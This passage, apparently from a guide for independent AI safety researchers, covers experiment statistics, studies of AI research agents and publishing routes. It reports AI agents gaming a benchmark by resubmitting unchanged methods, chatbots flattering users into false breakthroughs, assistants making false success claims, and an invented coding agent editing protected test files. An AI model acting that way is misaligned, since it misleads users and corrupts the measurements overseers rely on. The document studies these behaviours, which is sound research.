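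A comparison condition shows what the model does without the supposed cause. The obvious comparison is the same task without a threat. A better study would add a third version that replaces the threat with equally long and urgent but harmless text, such as an explanation that a customer is waiting. If the model lies equally often in both long versions, the threat itself probably isn't responsible.

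Blind scoring means judging each transcript without knowing which condition it came from. One person can do this with a short program that removes the instructions and shuffles the files. Some replies will reveal the condition by mentioning the threat, so the program should hide those sentences too. The scoring rule has to specify in advance how to score doubtful cases, such as whether "the tests should now pass" counts as a claim of success.

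A second scorer shows whether the rule is clear, but the usual percentage of agreement can mislead when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two people each mark 10% of transcripts as lies, completely at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, they have covered less than half the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

(90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.44.

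Before running the experiment, the researcher should also show the plan to a critic who expects the opposite result. The critic can then propose a comparison and say what outcome would be convincing. Once the results are in, both of them will be tempted to argue about the method. The critic can be wrong too, so the researcher doesn't need the critic's approval to go ahead.

### How many runs are enough

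Suppose the assistant makes no false claims in 30 runs. That sounds reassuring, but an assistant that lies 10% of the time would still get through 30 runs without lying about 4% of the time, because 0.9³⁰ is 0.042. To find the highest rate that the data leave reasonably open, set the chance of seeing no lies at 5% and solve for the rate p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 runs this gives 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

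| Runs without a single failure | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Comparing two conditions takes more data, because chance affects both. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, then roughly

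runs per condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 runs in each condition.

| True rates | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | About 30 |
| 10% and 30% | About 60 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
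| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |

With only 30 runs per condition, a researcher would detect the difference between lying rates of 10% and 20% about one time in five. Any difference that reached significance would also be exaggerated. If the assistant lied in three of the 30 ordinary runs, it would have to lie in about ten of the 30 threatening ones for the difference to be significant. The researcher would then report a gap of 23 percentage points when the true gap is 10.

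Repeating the same task many times is a poor substitute for using more tasks. If an assistant lies once about a particular task, it will probably do so again, so each repetition adds less information. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same task,

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Twenty tasks with ten runs each make 200 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, they contain only as much information about the general rate as 36 independent runs. Using the same tasks in both conditions recovers some of the lost information, because the researcher can compare the assistant's behaviour on each task with and without the threat.

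Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. Someone who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level, when there is no real effect on any of them, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Choosing one main outcome in the preregistration avoids this.

A researcher who studies short exchanges can usually afford more than 30 runs. At the prices assumed in the earlier budget, 400 calls cost $14. But 400 long agent runs would cost $2,500, so a researcher who studies agents may have to look only for large effects or shorten the tasks.

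### What AI agents did with real research questions

AI assistants can now write the code for such an experiment, run it and draft the paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can also do the research. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and more money for processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

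The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

The agents' projects shrank in much the same way as those of the newcomers Hobbhahn describes. The agents began with ambitious ideas similar to the human researchers', tested them on small or artificial data sets, and gave them up too soon. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

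The evidence comes from only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They disclosed this, published most of the records and collected predictions from 12 collaborators beforehand. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. Most of those who answered were wrong to expect that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The team repeated one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures.

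*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a similar experience with a chain of six AI agents. Three of the four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper failed. The fourth was accepted at a venue that required an AI as first author, so its acceptance is weak evidence of quality by ordinary standards.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on a small open-weight model and received a score based on several public benchmarks. They had to describe each method in writing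 before seeing its result, a form of preregistration.

For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team compared the agents with 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

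Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents could learn from every failure. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities, which suggests that getting a method right at the first attempt is hard.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, and the highest of many scores usually depends on it a lot. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed scores, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. With a standard deviation of three points, luck alone would raise the top score by about eight points.

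Anthropic's summary makes the gap on deception look larger than it was. It compares Claude's 85% of the possible improvement with the human researchers' 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

The team's monitor found agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A researcher who delegates experiments should therefore record every run and report how many runs came before the best one.

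### What remains for one person to add

The two studies are compatible. Agents can search thoroughly for a way to raise a score, but have trouble deciding what is worth measuring and when an idea deserves a better test. They make many more projects possible for someone with good judgement and little programming experience. Anthropic released the code for its automated researchers, and Chen and colleagues put the model fees at about $4 an hour per agent. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 plus processor rental, which a small grant could cover.

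The prospects are worse for someone who would mainly have contributed careful engineering on a well-defined problem, because a company can run hundreds of agents on the same benchmark. Outsiders who build research tools face similar competition. Anthropic added several features of the system built by the start-up founder mentioned earlier to Claude Code, its programming assistant. Even human direction added little in Chen and colleagues' study, where 30 runs that started from the human ideas performed about as well as 30 that started without them.

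One useful role is to find failures that nobody measures yet. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise when a problem is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Someone who notices a strange behaviour in ordinary use and builds a reliable test for it gives the agents a target. This work also requires much less computing power than training models.

Checking an AI agent's work is harder than it sounds. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss, leaving everyone falsely confident. A lone researcher who can't follow the statistics in an agent's report runs the same risk on a smaller scale.

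AI agents probably let an experienced independent researcher do more. They help a beginner less, because the agents lack the judgement that beginners most need to learn. Working in a team is one way to learn it, and independent researchers can do this too. Kirgis and colleagues' paper has 24 authors, five of whom give their affiliation as "Independent". The balance may change quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models.

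### False discoveries made with a chatbot

A chatbot can also persuade its user that a worthless idea is a breakthrough. In September 2025, the LessWrong user eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a guide for people who may have been misled in this way.

A user working alone with a chatbot can come to overrate their own vague idea, usually over a long conversation. The chatbot, which tends to agree with people, treats the idea as promising, then adds equations, code and new terms that make it look scientific. If the user has doubts, the chatbot may praise those doubts as a sign of rigour. Experts don't reply to the user's emails, so the user gets regular feedback only from the chatbot.

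The guide lists warning signs, including a conversation of more than eight turns, a chatbot that remembers earlier chats, no previous peer-reviewed work in the area, and words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". AI is among the most common subjects. An independent researcher on AI risk can easily match several of these signs while doing good work, so matching them is a reason to check an idea rather than abandon it.

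eggsyntax recommends three checks:

1. **Ask a different model.** Use a leading model that has never seen the idea, with memory and personalisation off. Attach a description without saying whose work it is, and ask whether the idea is valid and new and whether the mathematics is correct. Decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get.
2. **Test a prediction.** Turn the idea into a specific, measurable hypothesis that could be false. Preregister the prediction and the analysis, then run the experiment.
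3. **Ask people.** Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the data and the earlier checks, and politely ask for comments.

If the new model is critical, the user will want to show its answer to the original chatbot. The guide warns against this, because the chatbot that was wrong before will probably explain the criticism away. The new model can become just as agreeable in a long enough conversation.

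The first check takes only a few minutes, but a model's verdict is limited evidence. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that other tools criticised heavily, and the agents gave the favourable review too much weight. Most of the AI reviews rejected the papers, but both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

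Commenters thought the second check was too strict, because plenty of good science consists of observation, better instruments or new explanations of known results, without a new hypothesis and experiment. One commenter preferred to ask whether the person knows the current state of the field and has done the work needed to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse.

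Another reader found the guide while deep in a project that matched its description, and felt crushed. The reader half decided that the warning didn't apply and carried on, but couldn't find anyone willing to discuss the ideas. The reader also worried that such warnings might discourage people whose ideas are sound. A small test with a clear prediction is useful whether or not the ideas are right, because a stranger can check it without reading the whole theory.

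## Publishing the result and judging it

An independent researcher can put a finished study online the same day. Getting knowledgeable people to read it and look for mistakes is harder, and depends partly on where it appears. Researchers often publish in several places in turn. They might post on a forum, correct the mistakes commenters find, upload a paper to arXiv (the largest preprint server), and then submit it to a workshop or conference.

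| Route | Who can publish | Usual delay | Cost to the author | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal site | Anyone | None | Little or nothing | Only from readers the author can attract |
| LessWrong | Anyone, after moderators check the first post | Short | Free | Public comments and votes |
| Alignment Forum | People who have won existing members' trust | None for members, long for newcomers | Free | Comments from specialists |
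| arXiv | Authors with an endorsement in the field | Days to weeks | Free | Moderation, but no review |
| Workshop | Anyone whose paper the reviewers accept | Weeks to a few months | Often registration and travel | Usually short reviews |
| Conference | Anyone whose paper the reviewers accept | Three months or more | Registration and travel | Several written reviews |
| Journal | Anyone whose paper the reviewers accept | Months, sometimes over a year | From nothing to thousands of dollars | Detailed reviews and requests for changes |

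The last three routes don't normally require an affiliation, and the large machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. But someone usually has to register to present an accepted paper, and the fee can be more than the cost of all the computing in a small study. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an online journal, charges authors nothing, and its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims, so it suits a modest but careful result.

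### Getting a paper onto arXiv

Machine-learning researchers expect to find new papers on arXiv. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its subject area and is of scientific interest, but they don't verify the results.

First-time authors may need an endorsement from someone who has already published on arXiv in the same field. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute exempted them. arXiv ended that exemption to slow a rise in fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, automatic endorsement now requires both an institutional address and an earlier arXiv paper that the person co-wrote. Most independent researchers had no such address, so the change probably affects students more. It could still make endorsers harder to find, because more newcomers now need them.

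arXiv recommends asking someone the author knows. Otherwise, the author can look up the arXiv papers that the study cites, where a link below each abstract shows which of its authors can endorse. The author then sends one of them the draft and a six-character code. One approval is enough for a field. Endorsers don't have to check that the work is correct, only that it suits the field and that the author knows the basic facts. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of people at once, and it can still reject an endorsed paper.

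arXiv's endorsement system favours people with contacts. In January 2026, an independent researcher complained to arXiv about this, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. *Open Letter* (2026), the researcher's account of the exchange, reports that arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions". The researcher had proposed that arXiv provisionally accept papers from authors without an endorsement and review them itself. That would help outsiders, but it would give more work to arXiv, which adopted endorsement because it takes much less work than reviewing papers.

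The letter is on Zenodo, a public repository where anyone can deposit a document and get a permanent identifier. This lets authors without an endorser publish something others can cite, though fewer researchers will come across it there. Universities offer their members similar repositories, such as the Stanford Digital Repository.

### Reviews, position papers and AI-written submissions

arXiv's computer science section has an extra rule for review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. Since October 2025, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains, a journal or conference must have peer-reviewed and accepted such a paper before arXiv will consider it. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Language models had made them easy to write, and many were "little more than annotated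 bibliographies". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. It had accepted some reviews before, when they were of academic interest and came from researchers it knew.

The rule matters for conceptual work on AI risk. Someone with an argument but no new results must first get it accepted by a journal or conference, or else keep it on a forum. Acceptance at a workshop may not be enough. The rule doesn't apply to replications, re-analyses and experiments, because they report new results.

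arXiv is also limiting how much each person can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. Submissions to the artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold over the same period, according to The Insider (2026). Since 1 October, each person can submit only two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it.

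arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it decides what to expect of authors who use AI. The decision has sharpened a wider debate about how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output, as Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports. Two papers a month is more than most small projects need, so the backlog is a bigger problem for their authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a few people who send in many poor papers delay good ones by days to weeks, according to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026).

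Authors who draft with AI face a more serious risk, because arXiv can suspend them for a year if a paper contains AI output they clearly didn't check. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. An author working alone should open every reference before uploading the paper, since there may be no co-author to notice an invented one.

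### AI-written text on LessWrong

arXiv lets authors use AI as a tool, but LessWrong is stricter about who wrote the words. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put AI-written text in a block that names the model. Text that AI has heavily edited counts too. In the comments, a moderator put the limit somewhere between changing an occasional sentence and rewriting several in a row. Authors can use facts and arguments that they found with AI's help, as long as they write the text themselves.

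LessWrong's software scores posts for signs of AI writing outside the blocks marked as AI text and automatically rejects those above a threshold, including posts by established users. The rule for first-time users is closer to a complete ban, and moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly AI text, even if it is marked. People who don't write fluent English can write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation.

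The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. When authors write that a result surprised them, or that they are sure of a claim, readers learn something about what the authors think. If a model wrote the sentence, the authors may not think what it says, and may notice only when somebody questions it. AI editing can cause the same problem by adding qualifications or replacing words.

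One commenter's experience supports the moderators' worry. The commenter was dictating a long series of posts, having Claude tidy the transcripts and then editing them by hand. The result seemed fine to them, and they objected that the rule would make it unpublishable. On rereading, they found the tidied transcripts "basically useless" and rewrote almost every sentence. They mostly blamed the dictation, which had left out too much for other readers. But because the text read smoothly, they didn't notice the problem until most of the series was finished.

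Another commenter thought it more important to know whether a model had supplied the facts and arguments than whether it had written the sentences. This objection is strong for research, where an invented fact does more harm than a phrase written by AI. Authors can address it by saying which parts of the study AI did and how they checked them, even though LessWrong doesn't require this. The Effective Altruism Forum, whose policy is looser, asks authors to disclose their use of AI, makes low-quality posts less visible, and lets readers decide what is worth their time.

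### Is peer review worth the wait?

Many AI safety researchers publish only on forums and preprint servers. David Krueger, the Montreal professor quoted earlier, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues. In a 2023 LessWrong post, which Transformer quotes, he listed the three reasons they tended to give:

1. The people they want to talk to are already working with them.
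2. They don't know how to write machine-learning papers.
3. They are too busy with other things, and nobody wants to do it.

These reasons explain why people skip peer review, but they don't show that the field is better off without it. A better defence is that peer review is slow. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the leading edge of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write papers.

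Defenders also argue that the reviews are often poor. Reviewing technical papers is difficult and unpaid, and enough reviewers have handed the work to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, publicly condemned the practice. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually seen the important papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Acceptance therefore adds little to a paper's reach when its authors are well known.

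Critics reply that work that circulates only among friends and colleagues gets too little scrutiny. They can point to the complaint that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods, which a reviewer from the older field would probably have noticed. Krueger also warned that some unsupported claims on LessWrong lead academics to dismiss the people who post there.

Transformer adds that peer review, credentials and long training help scientists earn the public's trust, and cites a Pew survey in which a vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest. The survey is weak evidence about peer review, because people may trust scientists for other reasons. But a policymaker who doesn't know the field has few ways to judge a forum post, and is likely to give more weight to a paper that outside experts have accepted.

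Researchers can publish a preprint immediately and also submit it for review, which weakens the argument about delay. They get early comments from the forum and later criticism from reviewers who didn't choose to read the paper. Some conferences restrict how authors can publicise a paper under review, so authors should check the rules before posting.

Independent researchers have more to gain from peer review than established ones. Krueger's first reason doesn't apply to someone who works alone, and reviewers who can't see the authors' names won't dismiss a paper for having an unknown author. A preprint without outside criticism offers little protection, as the spread of Lawsen's joke reply to Apple showed.

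### A pilot study of ten papers

Peer reviewers read a paper but rarely repeat the experiment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, examines how often alignment papers cite evidence that somebody else has tested their central claim. Navaie counted a replication, an outside audit or a study in which outsiders tried to break the result as evidence. None of the ten papers in his July 2026 pilot cited any of these.

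Navaie gives a 95% interval of 0 to 28% for the share of alignment papers that cite outside verification. The practice may be uncommon rather than absent, since a small sample can miss it, just as the assistant that made no false claims in 30 runs might still make one occasionally. If 15% of all alignment papers did cite it, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about one time in five.

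The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the pilot's other weaknesses. Navaie judged every paper himself, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed. Seven of the ten papers came from two areas, training with human feedback and safety testing. His preregistered plan calls for at least 30 papers and a second coder, and he describes the pilot's figures as indicative. The result also supports his own proposal for a code of research practice that would require independent verification.

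A more basic problem with his measure is that researchers usually replicate a study after it comes out, so the original paper can't cite the replication. The pilot gives some evidence of how often authors arrange outside checks before publishing, but little of how often other people test the claims later. Finding that out would require searching the later literature for attempts to repeat each study, which would be a good small project.

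The pilot's other results are easier to interpret, though they come from the same ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met Navaie's standard for transparency. Authors seem willing to admit weaknesses, but less often provide what a reader would need to investigate them.

### Why replication suits small projects

A careful replication is a good first project, and it is useful to other people whether or not it confirms the original result. Someone with no connection to the authors or the company that made the model also has less reason to protect that result.

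Large organisations have reasons to leave replication to others. A non-profit usually has its own agenda, and a company may not want to spend time confirming a competitor's findings. A doctoral student may worry that examiners will see a replication as unoriginal. Originality matters less for an independent researcher who needs to show an employer or funder some reliable work.

The researcher should first check that the authors have released their prompts, code and model version, because small differences in set-up can change the result. It also helps to ask the authors, before running anything, what result would change their minds. They may point out a missing detail, and they will find it harder to dismiss the result afterwards.

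It's best to repeat the original study as closely as possible before changing anything. If the result holds, the researcher can then try new tasks or a newer model to see how far it extends. Repeating a study and changing it at the same time makes a different result hard to interpret, as it did for the Spanish team that retested Apple's puzzles.

### A checklist for readers and funders

These six checks work for most small empirical studies:

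1. **Claim.** What exactly did the researcher measure, and does the title go further than that?
2. **Comparison.** What happened without the supposed cause?
3. **Sample.** How many separate cases were there, how did the researcher choose them, and how uncertain is the result?
4. **Data and code.** Can a reader inspect the raw outputs and run the analysis again?
5. **Conflicts of interest.** Who paid, who supplied access to the model, and who benefits if readers believe the result?
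6. **Overturning the result.** What finding would make the author withdraw the claim?

A useful precaution in Navaie's scoring rules is to count only what a reader can verify from the paper and its linked files, and to give the lower of two scores when in doubt. A promise to release the code later should therefore earn no credit yet.

In an invented example, an independent researcher tells an AI coding agent to fix a program without changing its test files. In 7 of 20 runs, the agent changes a test file. The researcher publishes a post called "Leading AI Model Disobeys Humans a Third of the Time".

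The researcher measured how often one agent broke one instruction on a particular set of programming tasks, but the title makes this sound like a fact about the model in general. "Disobeys" also suggests that the agent understood the instruction and ignored it, though it may have lost track of it during a long task or misunderstood which files the instruction covered. A fairer title would be "A Coding Agent Changed Protected Test Files in 7 of 20 Runs".

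The post includes no comparison. The researcher could repeat the tasks with the protected files listed by name at the end of the instructions. If the agent then changed a test file in only 2 of 20 runs, that would suggest that unclear wording caused many of the original failures. It wouldn't be strong evidence, because even if the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

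The agent broke the instruction in seven of 20 runs, or 35%, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 57%. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be rare in this set-up, but the true rate could be less than one in five or more than half. The interval assumes that the 20 runs are independent. If the researcher ran four tasks five times each, and runs of the same task tended to end the same way, the 20 runs might contain only as much information as seven independent ones. The interval would then be roughly 11 to 70%. The result could also overstate how often the agent breaks instructions if the researcher tried several and reported only the one it broke most often.

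**Data and code.** The post quotes two striking transcripts, but readers need all 20 to check the scoring. Suppose that in two of the seven failures, the agent added a new test file and left the existing ones alone. Readers could disagree about whether that breaks the instruction. If it doesn't, the failure rate falls to 5 of 20, or 25%, with an interval of about 11 to 47%. The researcher should have decided how to score such cases before looking at the transcripts.

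**Conflicts of interest.** The researcher used free credits from a competitor of the company that made the agent, and mentions the post in a grant application. Both facts are reasons to look more carefully at choices that readers can't see from the count, such as which agent to test and which instruction to use. Neither fact makes the count wrong, and anyone with the transcripts can check it.

The researcher doesn't say in the post what would change their mind. They could reasonably commit to withdrawing the general claim if the agent changed test files in fewer than 5% of runs on 100 new tasks with a clearly worded instruction. Without such a commitment, they could explain away almost any failure to replicate the result.

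The post is still useful because it shows that this agent sometimes changes files it was told to leave alone, which a company using it would want to know. It doesn't show why this happens or how often it would happen elsewhere. A second researcher could run 100 different tasks with each version of the instruction. If the agent disobeyed the original instruction in 35 of its 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 26 to 45%. At the price assumed earlier for long agent runs, the 200 runs would cost $1,250.

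### What funders look for

A funder has to judge both the study and what its author will do next. *Independent research*, on the EA Forum, quotes Daniel Eth's evaluation of an independent researcher for the Long-Term Future Fund, in which he identified three risks. He worried most that people who work alone for a long time drift away from the field's real concerns and produce work of negligible value. He thought this applicant had avoided that through good research judgement and an understanding of the relevant areas.

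His second concern was a lack of feedback on particular projects and on the person's research skills. The third was that good independent work gets less attention than equally good work from an organisation, because the researcher has no colleagues to pass it around. He thought this had already happened to the applicant, whose research had fewer readers than it deserved.

The applicant had shown drafts to some senior researchers, and Eth suggested also posting them on the Effective Altruism Forum to get more feedback and attention. Public drafts also give funders something to judge besides a proposal, because they can see how the researcher responds to criticism and whether anyone in the field uses the results.

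Funders reasonably worry about drift, but they can take this too far. A field can be wrong about which questions matter, and one reason to fund independents is that they can work on what others neglect. An applicant with an unusual agenda can make the funder's decision easier by naming the people who would use the answer and explaining what those people would do differently. It also helps if the applicant shows that they know the standard view and have a specific reason to reject it, which someone who has lost touch with the field will find difficult.

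Eth's evaluation is one person's judgement of one applicant, so it shows what a funder may worry about, not how often grants to individuals fail. To measure the failure rate, a funder would have to follow everyone it paid, including those who left the field, and record what each promised and delivered. It would also have to follow applicants who narrowly missed out, because funders pick people who seem likely to do well anyway. If the two groups produced equally useful work over the next few years, the money made little difference. The Long-Term Future Fund has probably made enough grants to allow this comparison, if its records of applicants are good.
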